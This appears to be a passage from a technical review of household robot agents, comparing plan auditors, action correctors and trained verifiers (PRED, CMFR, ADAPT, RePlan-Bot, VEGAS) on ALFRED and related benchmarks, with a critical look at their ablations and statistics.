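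Better reasoning would not have prevented many of the failures. Farag and colleagues looked at 30 sub-goals that still failed after the model had proposed missing steps. The model had identified the wrong steps in only four cases. In 16 others the agent couldn't find an object, and in the remaining ten the proposed steps were right but the agent couldn't carry them out, perhaps because it was standing in the wrong spot.

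### Before a failure or after it

A check before the action is most useful when the simulator would accept the mistake. PRED can catch a plan to make coffee in the wrong container or to move a pillow from the sofa to the sofa. Neither mistake produces an error message, so CMFR's first three stages never begin.

Recovery works better for obstacles that nobody listed in advance. PRED has no comparison for a full sink, whereas CMFR's language model can identify the problem from the list of the sink's contents. One agent could use both approaches, but neither paper tests this.

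Kim and colleagues argue that acting early also matters because some failures, such as spilling milk on the floor, are irreversible. Their TEACh and ALFRED scores don't measure this advantage well, because when AI2-THOR rejects an action, the agent loses a step and may move closer to the limit on failures, but there is no spill to clean up. Preventing a failure could matter much more for a physical robot.

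### TfD scores since JARVIS

| Agent | Source of information about objects | Success in unseen TfD rooms |
|---|---|---|
| JARVIS (2022) | Camera | 1.80% |
| DANLI (2022) | Camera | 7.98% |
| HELPER (2023) | Camera | 13.73% |
| MSI (2024), an extension of HELPER | Camera | 14.54% |
| PRED (2024) | Camera | 19.77% |
| CMFR (2025), recovery switched off | Simulator | 22.05% |
| CMFR (2025) | Simulator | 31.20% |

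PRED has the highest score in this table among the agents that interpret camera images themselves. CMFR has the highest score overall, but it gets the identity, state and position of each object it observes from the simulator. That is a large advantage, because HELPER, when given true depth and object outlines, scored about as high as CMFR did with recovery switched off.

Newer results don't always fit into such a table. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026), for example, uses TEACh to evaluate a method for writing robot control programs quickly, but defines its own three test scenarios, so its scores may not be comparable with TfD or EDH results.

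### ADAPT: waiting for the microwave

PRED switches off a running microwave so that the agent can open it, but if somebody else is heating their lunch, it would be better to wait. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark for situations like this, and a module, also called ADAPT, that helps existing agents handle them.

DynAfford uses ALFRED's method for generating tasks, but in about half of its episodes something the agent needs is unavailable at the start. A microwave may be in use, a pan may need cleaning after earlier use, or a cloth may be dirty. The problem isn't in the instruction, which might be only "Put cloth into the drawer", but the episode counts as a success only if the cloth is clean when it goes in. An occupied microwave becomes free after a while, so the agent has to wait and try again.

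ADAPT checks skills at the action level. Before the agent acts on an object that might be unavailable, a vision-language model compares the current view with images of the object in usable and unusable states. If the object looks unusable, ADAPT stores the planned action and uses a language model to choose what to do first, such as waiting or cleaning the object. The agent then returns to the stored action.

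Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model, LLaVA with seven billion parameters, on recordings of correct performances. They added ADAPT to FILM and CAPEAM, and gave CAPEAM the correct sub-goals so that planning errors wouldn't obscure the result. These are success rates in unseen rooms, in percent:

| Agent | Everything usable | Something unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| FILM | 16.73 | 1.82 |
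| FILM with ADAPT | 21.51 | 10.75 |
| CAPEAM | 37.05 | 1.41 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.24 | 3.65 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT, using GPT-4o for vision | 37.25 | 1.41 |

The unmodified agents almost never succeeded when an object was unavailable. ADAPT helped, but even with correct sub-goals CAPEAM failed more than 96% of those tasks. The 493 tasks with an unavailable object come from 101 demonstrations, each described in several ways, so the effective sample is smaller than 493.

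FILM's success rate rose from 9.34% to 16.18% with ADAPT, but better handling of unavailable objects explains only part of the gain. Of the 68 additional successes, 24 came from tasks in which every object was usable, where ADAPT has nothing to fix. Chen and colleagues also gave FILM a new component for reading instructions, which might explain some of the difference if only the version with ADAPT had it.

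Their ablation figures differ from the main results, and they don't explain why. When an object is unavailable, CAPEAM scores 6.15% in the ablation alone and 27.69% with ADAPT. A set of rules with access to the simulator's true object states scores 46.15%. All three percentages match whole numbers out of 65, so the ablation may use a small subset of the tasks. If the comparison with the rules is fair, much of the remaining difficulty is in seeing that an object is unavailable, not in choosing what to do about it.

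In one example, CAPEAM had to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop, but the microwave was occupied. CAPEAM tried to open the microwave, failed, and began turning right and left. The microwave became free during this time, but CAPEAM had no record of the action it had abandoned and never tried again. The episode failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, the agent waited, opened the microwave when it was free, and finished in 206 steps.

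ADAPT can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete. In another episode, the agent had to cook a potato in a microwave that nobody was using, and CAPEAM completed the task without ADAPT. With ADAPT, only half of the microwave was in view, and the vision model failed to recognise it. The agent turned away, mistook a dishwasher for the microwave and judged it unavailable. It waited for the dishwasher, then tried to open it, and the task failed.

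The check also slows the agent down. The average episode took 211 seconds with ADAPT and 73 seconds without it. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the extra actions, such as waiting. But the average number of steps rose only from 358 to 371, and loading the model accounts for 33 seconds of the increase. The remaining 105 seconds or so is a lot for 13 extra steps and model calls that take 0.2 seconds each.

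## RePlan-Bot: separate checks on the plan and on each movement

RePlan-Bot, a 2026 agent for ALFRED, checks its plan and its movements separately. A language model called the auditor edits the list of sub-goals, and a small vision model called the corrector can replace a primitive action before the agent carries it out. A third part uses a language model's common sense to decide where to look for missing objects. RePlan-Bot's designers tested the agent without each check. JARVIS also has separate rules for its plan and its movements, but nobody has removed either set to measure what it contributes.

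### CAPEAM, the base system

RePlan-Bot adds these parts to CAPEAM, the agent that Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Context-Aware Planning and Environment-Aware Memory for Instruction Following Embodied Agents* in 2023. CAPEAM's planner first predicts up to three objects from the instruction: the object to move, a container to carry it in, and the destination. A second network writes the steps with placeholders, and the program fills in the predicted objects, so the plan refers to the same objects throughout. Without this method, an agent told to put an egg in a bowl planned to pick up a potato.

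Each sub-goal also has a slot for the object's location. Another learned network expands (Pickup, Plate, Cabinet) into opening the cabinet, taking the plate and closing the cabinet. CAPEAM can therefore add an Open step by itself, but only if the sub-goal includes the cabinet.

CAPEAM also keeps a memory of what it has changed. It records where it put objects down, so that it doesn't move the same apple twice, and where it sliced something, so that it can go back for a slice. If a plate becomes hard to recognise with an apple on it, the agent reuses the plate's last known outline.

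The planner's action sequences matched the reference in 77% of unseen validation tasks, while the whole agent completed 46% of unseen test tasks. The two figures come from different rooms, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that about three in ten tasks failed despite a correct plan, and that up to a quarter of plans had errors for a task-level check to repair.

### The auditor

The auditor runs once before the agent moves, and again whenever a sub-goal takes too many steps. It uses the instruction, the current sub-goals and what the agent has observed in the room.

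The auditor can repair a plan by adding (Open, Cabinet) before a pickup when the object is behind a closed door. In a similar case, an agent without the auditor was told to chill a tomato and put it in the microwave, and it kept pushing the tomato against the closed microwave door. The audited plan included opening the door first.

Another repair changes Cup to Mug because a mug is in view. A precondition test wouldn't prompt this change, since picking up a cup is a legal step. The repair is also riskier than adding an Open step, because seeing a mug is only weak evidence that the room has no cup. If the person wanted a cup and it is in a cupboard, the auditor has turned a correct plan into one that can't succeed.

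Swapping one object for another doesn't require a language model at all. FLARE, an agent from Kim, Kim and Choi, in *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning For Learning Embodied Agents*, counts the steps in which it has failed to find its target. When the count passes a threshold, it replaces the target with the most similar object it has seen so far:

V* = argmax cos(Enc(O), Enc(Vᵢ))

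Here O is the name of the missing object, Vᵢ is the name of the i-th object seen, and Enc turns a name into a list of numbers. In one episode, the instruction included "the step with the statue on it", and the planner output a nonexistent object, StatueStep, which FLARE replaced with Shelf. Removing this mechanism lowered FLARE's success rate in unseen test rooms from 31.79% to 30.28%.

The auditor can add a missing Open step, which FLARE's replacement rule can't do because it works by comparing names. The auditor also makes swaps, but a method that needs much less compute could make those too. RePlan-Bot's ablation doesn't separate the effects of added steps and swaps, so most of the auditor's benefit might come from either one.

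The step limit is a crude trigger for the later audits because a slow sub-goal, such as a search of a large kitchen, can exceed it just as an impossible one can. It also misses mistakes that the agent makes quickly, such as putting the wrong object on the table in a few steps and moving on to the next sub-goal. PRED's comparisons with the camera image can catch some of these errors.

The RePlan-Bot paper also includes a simulated tabletop example in which a yellow block sits behind an orange one and a blue one. RePlan-Bot revised its plan to clear the two blocks in the way first, while the comparison system followed a fixed plan and never moved them. Both systems used GPT-4o to write sub-goals and shared the same controller, which had privileged information, so the difference came from replanning and search. This is a single example with no success rate.

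### The corrector

The corrector is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. It takes the current camera image and the planned primitive action, and returns either the same action or a different one. Its designers give three examples:

| Planned action | What is wrong | What the agent needs to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The agent is too far away | Get closer |
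| Put an object down | The camera is pointing too low | Look up |
| Move | Something blocks the path | Get around the obstacle |

Blocked movement was JARVIS's most common action failure. The corrector can act before the first collision. It uses the camera image, so an error in the map doesn't necessarily affect its output.

The corrector learned which actions go with which views from recorded executions, not from general common sense. Its training included no explicit rule that arms have a limited reach and no text about kitchens. A model trained only on successful actions, like those in ALFRED's demonstrations, would learn to return every action unchanged. To learn a correction, the model needs examples in which the planned action was wrong and another was right.

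Knowledge of this kind is also specific to one body. An ALFRED agent moves 25 centimetres at a time and sees the room from a particular height. "Too far away" looks different to a taller robot with a longer arm, so the corrector would need new recordings. The auditor's knowledge that cabinets have doors would still apply.

The corrector receives only the image and the planned action, so although it may be able to detect that a mug is out of reach, it can't determine whether the task requires that mug.

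In *ESCAPE*, Qian, He and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict, from the camera image and the map, which types of object the agent could handle from where it is standing. A planner with full knowledge of the room supplied the labels for 332,432 training images. ESCAPE uses the predictions to interrupt a planned route when, for instance, a closer potato comes within reach. Without this mechanism, its success rate in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.27% to 57.13%. ESCAPE and RePlan-Bot both learn how close the agent has to be, which JARVIS sets with a rule.

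### The object search

The third part chooses where to look and doesn't check any proposal. It uses a language model to list furniture that might hold the missing object, such as a sofa for a credit card. RePlan-Bot's map records each sofa separately, so the agent can inspect them one after another. In the designers' example, the agent found the card this way.

With this part removed, the agent went back to a U-Net, a network that produces a heat map of likely locations. The ablation thus compares two ways of searching, and the loss it measures is presumably smaller than the loss from having no guidance at all.

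### What each part adds

These are results in ALFRED's unseen test rooms, in percent, for agents that received step-by-step instructions as well as the goal:

| Version | Success | Change from full | Goal-condition success | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RePlan-Bot | 47.61 | | 60.29 | 21.89 |
| No auditor | 44.74 | −2.87 | 57.87 | 20.24 |
| No corrector | 45.20 | −2.41 | 58.35 | 19.22 |
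| No commonsense search | 45.91 | −1.70 | 59.98 | 20.95 |
| CAPEAM, as rerun by RePlan-Bot's designers | 43.17 | −4.44 | 56.52 | 20.13 |

The unseen test set has 1,529 instructions, so the auditor accounts for about 44 completed tasks, the corrector for 37 and the search for 26. The seven-task difference between the auditor and the corrector is too small to show that checking the plan matters more than checking movements. In seen rooms, the losses were 3.19, 2.08 and 0.91 points, respectively.

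The corrector has a noticeable effect on path length. Qian and colleagues divide path-weighted success by plain success to measure how direct an agent's successful routes are. This ratio is 0.47 for CAPEAM and 0.46 for full RePlan-Bot, but only 0.43 for RePlan-Bot without the corrector. That version completed more tasks than CAPEAM but still had a lower path-weighted score. The auditor and the search seem to help the agent complete more tasks but add steps, most of which the corrector offsets by avoiding failed attempts.

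RePlan-Bot's path-weighted success in unseen rooms is listed as 21.89% both with and without step-by-step instructions, although plain success differs by nearly three points, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The results for seen rooms have no such duplicate and show the same pattern, with 0.48 for CAPEAM, 0.47 for the full system and 0.44 without the corrector.

The relative importance of the two checks probably depends on task length. Zhai, Sha and Li (2026), in *AtomTree*, sorted FLARE's failures in seen validation rooms by cause. When the reference plan had seven steps or fewer, bad plans caused 38.9% of the failures and failed interactions 35.2%. On longer tasks, bad plans caused 68.7% of the failures. An auditor should therefore help most on long tasks, and a corrector should matter relatively more on short ones. FLARE learned to plan from only 100 examples, so bad plans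 probably cause a larger share of its failures than of RePlan-Bot's. RePlan-Bot's results aren't broken down by task length, so they can't directly test whether the importance of each check changes with it.

AtomTree itself replans. Given what the agent is holding and can see, a language model either splits the current goal into smaller ones or chooses an action. If an action fails or stalls, the model returns to the larger goal that the action served and replans that part. In unseen validation rooms, this replanning raised success from 40.19% to 42.39%, about as much as the auditor did. Adding a memory of past actions and objects had raised it by 15 points, mostly because the agent no longer forgot what it had done, such as washing the lettuce.

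### Do the two checks depend on each other?

The three losses add up to 6.98 points, but RePlan-Bot's total gain over the base system is only 4.44 points, so its parts do not each account for success on a separate group of tasks.

As with PRED's checks, some tasks may need more than one part and so count towards more than one loss. For example, the plan might leave out opening a cabinet, and the agent might then stop too far from the mug inside. If this explains the whole difference, the average rescued task needed about 1.6 of the three parts. That average can leave out tasks that either of two parts could rescue, because removing only one of them doesn't make the task fail and so adds to neither loss.

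The sums don't establish any of this, because the total gain is measured from CAPEAM as a substitute for RePlan-Bot with all three parts removed, a version missing from the ablation table. If RePlan-Bot's other changes to CAPEAM affected the score, the total gain is off by that amount. If RePlan-Bot without the three parts scored 40.63%, about two and a half points below CAPEAM, the losses would add up exactly to the total gain, and there would be no interaction to explain.

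Chance could also produce the excess. The full system's score is used in all three losses but only once in the total gain, so if luck raised that score by one point, the sum of the losses would be three points too high and the total gain one point too high. If the five runs were independent samples, the standard error of the 2.54-point excess would be about 3.6 points, though the true error should be smaller because the versions attempted the same tasks. The seen rooms also show an excess in the same direction, 6.18 against 4.44, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't make up for the missing version.

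To find out how the two checks interact, RePlan-Bot's designers would need only one more run, with both checks off and the object search still on. If the checks work independently, that version should score

47.61 − 2.87 − 2.41 = 42.33%.

A higher score would mean that many tasks need both checks, since removing the second would lower the score less than expected, while a lower score would mean that each check partly makes up for the loss of the other.

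Two of the earlier agents show what this looks like with all four runs in place. These are success rates in unseen test rooms, in percent:

| Agent and its two parts | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM: planning around fixed objects; memory | 39.83 | 41.66 | 42.25 | 46.11 | 44.08 |
| FLARE: choosing examples by image and text; object replacement | 28.58 | 30.28 | 30.35 | 31.79 | 32.05 |

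CAPEAM's parts together gained two points more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because remembering where an object is helps only if the plan involves the right object. FLARE's parts together gained almost exactly the sum. Kim and colleagues call FLARE's two parts complementary because the agent does better with both than with either alone, but that would also be true if each part helped independently of the other.

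### How firm the gains are

The RePlan-Bot paper reports one score per version, without repeated runs or error bars. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two versions would be about 1.8 points. The auditor's gain would be 1.6 standard errors, the corrector's 1.3, the search's 0.9 and the total gain about 2.5.

The evidence may be stronger than that because every version attempted the same tasks, but its strength depends on how many outcomes changed, which the published scores don't show. If removing the auditor changed the results of 100 tasks, a net loss of 44 would be very hard to attribute to chance. If it changed 600, with gains and losses mostly cancelling out, a net loss of 44 would be under two standard errors. The small number of test scenes also limits the evidence. Shridhar and colleagues drew all 1,529 unseen test instructions from eight scenes,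 so a quirk of one kitchen can affect many tasks. Repeated runs would be practical, since Qian and colleagues averaged ESCAPE's ablations over three runs with different random seeds.

Kim and colleagues originally reported 46.11% for CAPEAM, the base system, but RePlan-Bot's designers got 43.17% when they reran it in the same setting. This 2.94-point difference gives some idea of how much scores can vary between runs, and it is larger than the effect of any single part of RePlan-Bot. RePlan-Bot's total gain is 4.44 points over the rerun but 1.50 points over the original figure.

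The original CAPEAM paper also tested a version that expands sub-goals with hand-written action templates instead of a learned network. It scored 49.84%, two points above full RePlan-Bot. The RePlan-Bot paper describes the system's actions without the corrector as predefined, so the template version may be closer to the system RePlan-Bot was built on. The comparisons in RePlan-Bot's own table are still the fairest test of its parts, but they don't show that adding the checks beats the best version of CAPEAM.

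The results also leave out false alarms. The corrector's 37 additional successes are a net figure, so it could have rescued 37 tasks and spoiled none, or rescued 137 and spoiled 100. In the second case, it would have far more room for improvement and would be riskier to add to a better agent. False alarms matter especially at this level because the corrector checks every primitive action, and an ALFRED demonstration averages 50 of them. If it wrongly changed 1% of correct actions, it would make about one such mistake every two tasks. Many of these mistakes would add only a step or two, such as an unnecessary turn, and the improved path-weighted score suggests that useless corrections aren't common enough to cancel the benefit.

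The most useful count for the auditor would be how often it replaced a correct object. The designers could get it by comparing the plan before and after each audit with the objects the task required.

The reported results also omit the system's overhead, both the number of calls to the language model and the time per episode. The auditor's overhead depends on the step limit, because a low limit brings more audits and a high one leaves the agent stuck for longer. FLARE avoids using a language model for replanning because repeated calls are expensive. The corrector is small, but it adds overhead too because it runs before every action.

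### Comparison with stronger agents

RePlan-Bot's designers describe its results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out several agents with higher scores. On the same unseen test with step-by-step instructions, Qian and colleagues list 56.50% for the earlier agent DISCO, 57.82% for ThinkBot, also an earlier agent, and 60.79% for ESCAPE. Given only the goal, RePlan-Bot scores 44.79%, DISCO 54.70% and ESCAPE 56.04%.

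ESCAPE takes its language component from FILM and does not use a language model to check its plans. Its design concentrates on mapping and control. It updates a 3D memory from each image without estimating depth, which avoids the errors that put JARVIS's obstacles in the wrong place. Not carrying this memory from one step to the next reduced success in unseen validation rooms from 61.27% to 27.16%, a loss many times larger than that from removing any part of RePlan-Bot.

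Nobody has added RePlan-Bot's checks to an agent of this strength. The auditor might help such an agent about as much, since better vision doesn't repair a plan with a missing step. The corrector would probably help less, because an agent with a more accurate map makes fewer of the mistakes the corrector fixes, and the corrector would have more chances to wrongly change a correct action.

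## VEGAS: a trained verifier that chooses among proposed actions

VEGAS (Verifier-Guided Action Selection) is an action-level check on skills such as "pick up the apple". At each step the policy proposes several skills, a verifier scores each one, and the agent carries out the skill with the best score. RePlan-Bot's corrector, by contrast, produces its own replacement for a bad movement. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) tested VEGAS with a verifier trained for the job and with an untrained one. On average, only the trained verifier helped.

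### From sixteen proposals to one skill

The policy in the main experiments is Qwen2.5-VL, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned on successful episodes. It writes a few lines of reasoning and then an action. Such a policy normally acts on its most probable output, but VEGAS samples N outputs with some randomness so that they can differ.

The verifier receives the instruction, the previous actions, the current camera image and one candidate with its reasoning. It writes its own reasoning and ends with a verdict, yes or no, on whether the action advances the task. The verdict can change from one attempt to the next, so VEGAS collects M verdicts on each candidate and averages them. If v(n, m) is 1 when the m-th verdict on candidate n is yes and 0 when it is no, then

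σ(n) = [v(n, 1) + v(n, 2) + … + v(n, M)] / M

n* = argmax σ(n)

where σ(n) is the candidate's score and n* is the one the agent carries out. The main experiments use N = 16 and M = 5.

Suppose the agent is at the sink and has to put a sports object on the brown table. With three candidates, the scores might be:

| Candidate | Five verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | No, no, yes, no, no | 0.2 |
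| Go to the TV stand | Yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 0.8 |
| Put the held object on the brown table | No, no, no, no, no | 0.0 |

The agent goes to the TV stand and looks for a ball there. The numbers are made up, but in one episode the policy did propose the sponge, and the trained verifier rejected it because a sponge isn't a sports object. JARVIS's rules would have accepted the sponge, since sponges are movable and the agent's hand was empty.

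VEGAS ranks proposals but cannot reject them all. If every candidate scores zero, the formula still selects one. A false alarm therefore does harm only if a wrong candidate then scores higher than the right one.

The method also can't produce an action that the policy never proposed. To measure how often this happens, Singhi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check sets of candidates for a correct action on LangR, one of their two benchmarks. By this measure, 68% of sets of two contained at least one, as did 79% of sets of four and 89% of sets of ten. So even a perfect verifier choosing among ten candidates would have no correct action to pick about 11% of the time.

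o3 must have been strict, or the sampled steps unusually hard. If 32% of steps offered no correct action and every wrong action ruined the task, an agent would finish an eight-step task about 5% of the time, but the policy finishes 65% of its tasks without any verifier. Many of the actions that o3 marked as wrong were probably recoverable, such as looking for an object in the wrong place first.

The score ignores how often the policy proposes an action. An action that appears in 15 of 16 samples loses to one that appears once if the latter gets one more yes. This lets the verifier choose a good action that the policy rarely proposes, but it also lets a wrong action win by chance. Suppose 15 candidates are wrong in a way the verifier can't detect, so each verdict is a coin toss. Each candidate has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five yeses, and the chance that at least one does is about 38%. Sampling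 more candidates therefore helps only if the verifier is fairly reliable.

Both benchmarks use a perfect controller, so an agent that chooses "go to the sofa" always gets there. Preconditions still apply, so the agent can't pick up something out of reach, but blocked movements, JARVIS's most common failure, can't happen. The results therefore show how much the check helps an agent choose the right skill, but not how much it would help an agent that often fails to carry out its skills.

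### Failures written by a language model

ALFRED's demonstrations contain no wrong actions for a verifier to learn from. LangR has no demonstrations, so Singhi and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes from an existing policy and threw away the failures, which were under 3% of the total.

The model o3 produced the failures for the verifier's training data by rewriting each of about 4,500 successful LangR episodes and 6,500 ALFRED ones so that the agent makes a mistake. It also explained, for every action in the original and rewritten episodes, whether the action advances the task. The verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions from these episodes.

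| Kind of mistake | Instruction | What the agent does in the invented episode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Move a cleanser to the black table | Picks up a bowl |
| Wrong receptacle | Put a plum and a plate on the TV stand | Takes the plum to a low table near the sofa |
| Violated precondition | Pick up the tennis racket between the beds and turn on the lamp | Tries to grab the racket before finding it |

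o3 is prompted to generate mistakes that an agent might plausibly make, such as picking up an orange, rather than a remote control, when the task needs an apple. It is also instructed to write the agent's reasoning as though the agent believed it was right. This matters because the real policy's reasoning will sound just as confident when it is wrong, and the verifier has to detect the error anyway.

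Each action has its own label. In the bowl episode, the agent first goes to the kitchen counter. o3 marks that step as correct because the cleanser might be there too, so only the pickup is labeled wrong.

o3 invented both the actions and their outcomes, and nobody ran the episodes in a simulator, so the labels depend on o3's assumptions about how the simulated home works. The mistakes in the episodes are also o3's guesses at where a small policy goes wrong. With data from a cheaper teacher, Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent's success rate on LangR was 69%, compared with 71% with data from o3.

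Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to robot arms in *Guardian*. They altered successful recordings from a simulator and real robots to create a dataset of about 36,000 examples covering both planning and execution failures. The verifier they trained on it raised the success rate of a language-model-based policy.

A verifier can instead be trained on real failures. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let a robot-arm policy attempt each task 100 times and labelled every motion with the outcome of the whole attempt. The labels correctly record how each attempt ended, but a good motion early in a failed attempt gets the same label as the motion that caused the failure.

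In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agent also samples several household actions, and a model scores each one from 0 to 100 before the agent acts. Afterwards, another model assesses the result, and reassesses earlier actions once their consequences are visible. For example, putting a small object in the most accessible compartment looks fine until there is no room left for a larger one. Both the scoring model and the policy train on these later assessments during the task.

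### Trained against untrained

LangR, set in Habitat 2.0, has eight groups of 100 instructions that differ in wording or structure from those in training. EB-ALFRED, the ALFRED part of EMBODIEDBENCH, has six groups of 50 tasks. These tasks come from ALFRED's seen validation split, so they test new instructions in rooms that appeared in training, although Singhi and colleagues describe the rooms in both benchmarks as previously unseen.

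These are average success rates, in percent:

| Agent | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy (3B) alone | 65 | 44 |
| With an untrained Qwen verifier (3B) | 64 | 44 |
| With a trained Qwen verifier (3B) | 71 | 49 |
| Gemma policy (4B) alone | Not tested | 48 |
| With an untrained Gemma verifier (4B) | Not tested | 48 |
| With a trained Gemma verifier (4B) | Not tested | 51 |

The best evidence is the difference between the two verifiers, because they start from the same model and choose among samples from the same policy. On LangR, the trained verifier leads by seven points, or about 56 of 800 tasks, and the averages varied by only one or two points over three runs. On EB-ALFRED, it leads by five points, or about 15 of 300 tasks, which would be little more than one standard error if the two sets of results were independent samples. The evidence is stronger than that because both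 verifiers attempted the same tasks, and Gemma's smaller gain is in the same direction.

It is harder to conclude that the untrained verifier contributed nothing, because the policy alone uses its most probable output, while both verifiers choose from random samples, which may be worse on average. The untrained verifier could have chosen slightly better than chance, but only enough to make up for the poorer samples. Comparing it with a random choice among the 16 candidates would have settled this.

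Singhi and colleagues compared VEGAS with a majority vote, in which the agent carries out the action that the policy proposes most often. Both methods used 96 model calls. VEGAS used 16 to propose candidates and 80 to verify them, five for each candidate, while the vote used all 96 for proposals. Voting also improved the policy's performance on EB-ALFRED, but by less than VEGAS did, so some of the benefit of extra sampling doesn't require a verifier.

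### Uneven gains

The averages hide large differences between groups of tasks. These are success rates for the Qwen policy, in percent:

| Group of tasks | Policy alone | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR: move three objects | 64 | 65 | 82 |
| LangR: ignore irrelevant text | 85 | 85 | 92 |
| LangR: move every object of one kind | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| LangR: objects described, not named | 59 | 48 | 62 |
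| EB-ALFRED: long tasks | 22 | 24 | 34 |
| EB-ALFRED: common sense | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| EB-ALFRED: visual appearance | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The largest gain came from tasks with three objects, when the policy had trained on tasks with at most two. These tasks account for almost 40% of the average improvement on LangR. A policy that has always stopped after two objects may do so again, and a verifier that compares each proposal with the instruction can catch the error.

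The untrained verifier reduced success most on instructions that describe an object without naming it, such as "a yellow curved fruit" for a banana. Success on these instructions fell by 11 points, even though they seem ideally suited to general knowledge. The trained verifier raised it by three points.

The trained verifier improved success on EB-ALFRED except on the visual appearance tasks, which identify an object by its colour or shape. Success on these fell from 48% to 41% with Qwen and from 56% to 53% with Gemma. The verifier might have learned little about colour and shape from the invented failures, since o3 wrote them as text. But the same Qwen verifier helped much weaker policies on the same tasks, raising a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32% to 47%. Perhaps it is good enough to correct a policy that is usually wrong but not one that is right half the time, as in the break-even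 calculation. The group has only 50 tasks, though, so a seven-point drop is three or four tasks.

Gemma's results by task group differ from Qwen's. Gemma lost three points on long tasks, where Qwen gained 12. On the common-sense tasks, Gemma's untrained verifier raised success from 50% to 55%, almost as much as the trained one (56%).

### A small verifier for large policies

The trained three-billion-parameter verifier also helped policies that it had never seen in training. None of these larger models had any special training for ALFRED. These are EB-ALFRED success rates, in percent:

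| Policy | Alone | With the trained Qwen verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 30 | 38 |
| InternVL-3.5, 38B | 24 | 35 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 19 | 23 |

This is useful for anyone who can run a large model but can't train it. Still, 38% is below the 44% that the small Qwen policy reached by itself after training on ALFRED. The verifier was also trained on ALFRED, so some of its benefit may come from knowledge of the benchmark. For example, an agent in EB-ALFRED has to "find" a racket before it can pick one up, and a large model may not have learned that rule.

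Much stronger policies were already available. *RoboAgent* (2026), a paper on another household planner, lists EB-ALFRED scores of 56.3% for GPT-4o, 62.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 67.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all without task-specific training or a verifier. These older models all beat the best VEGAS result. Nobody has tried the VEGAS verifier on policies this good.

### What training added

The experiment suggests that an untrained verifier is little help to a policy trained on the task, but not that general common sense is useless as a check. The untrained verifier is the original three-billion-parameter model, and the policy is the same model after training on thousands of ALFRED or LangR episodes. The verifier therefore has less knowledge of the task than the policy, and it would be surprising if it helped. Similarly, when VerifyLLM used a small Llama model to check plans, the model improved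 them little and sometimes made them worse.

Some of what the verifier learned isn't common sense. In one ALFRED task, the agent had to move a book to "the large comfortable lounging spot", and the policy proposed finding an armchair. The trained verifier rejected this because the phrase refers to the sofa in that environment. Many people would have chosen the armchair too. The verifier had learned how the benchmark's instructions tend to use words, which general knowledge wouldn't have taught it.

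Training didn't remove ordinary mistakes either. When the task was to leave a clean "flipping tool" on a wooden table, the policy proposed finding a knife. The trained verifier accepted this, reasoning that a flipping tool is a knife, but the right object was a spatula. The policy and the verifier started from the same model and learned from the same teacher, so they may well make the same mistakes. A verifier from another model family might catch more of them.

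The verifier's explanations aren't a reliable guide to its verdicts. In another episode, the agent was holding a lettuce that belonged in the fridge, and the policy proposed closing the fridge door. The verifier correctly rejected this, but its stated reason was that the lettuce had to remain inside to stay fresh. The lettuce wasn't inside, and keeping it fresh there would be a reason to close the door.

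A more informative test would have used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as an untrained verifier for the small policy. Singhi and colleagues ran that model as a policy but report no such test. A larger model might do better, since the untrained o4-mini did well at finding mistakes in TEACh sessions for Hariharan and colleagues. But finding mistakes in a finished session is easier than choosing the next step during a task.

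### Larger verifiers without training

The tests of large untrained verifiers mostly involve robot arms, where the proposals are short motions and not household skills. Their results conflict.

In *EVE*, Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025) used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a robot-arm policy called π0. One verifier chooses among five of the policy's proposed paths, drawn onto the camera image. Another picks a recovery move from a fixed list. EVE then steers the policy's motion towards their choices. On four simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, average success rose from 72.2% with the policy alone to 76.2% with EVE. RoboMonkey, a verifier trained on 20 million synthetic examples, scored 71.2%.

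In this case the untrained verifiers beat the trained one. EVE also runs its verifiers only when a failure detector flags erratic motion, whereas VEGAS checks every step, including the many that were fine. A larger share of the actions EVE checks are therefore wrong, so its verifiers can raise more false alarms before they do harm.

Hsieh and colleagues ran the newest direct comparison of trained and untrained verifiers. The policy, π0.5, controls a simulated arm doing small household chores, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. It proposes two motions at a time, and the verifier picks one. The untrained verifiers were GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, used without further training. The trained one was a tiny network of 845,000 parameters that learned from the policy's own attempts.

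| Method | Average success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 78.8% | 0.68 s |
| Random choice between two motions | 77.5% | 0.69 s |
| Tiny trained verifier | 82.3% | 0.72 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | No higher than the trained verifier | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5 | No higher than the trained verifier | 27.7 s |

So even a leading model of late 2026 failed to beat a verifier several thousand times smaller than the one in VEGAS. But common sense was hard to apply here. Each candidate was a list of eight small arm movements, of seven numbers each, and both candidates usually had the same aim. Knowing that a bowl belongs in a drawer doesn't help to choose between two ways of reaching for it. The GPT models also received a less complete record of earlier steps, without images from the wrist camera, and GPT-5 attempted only 60 episodes.

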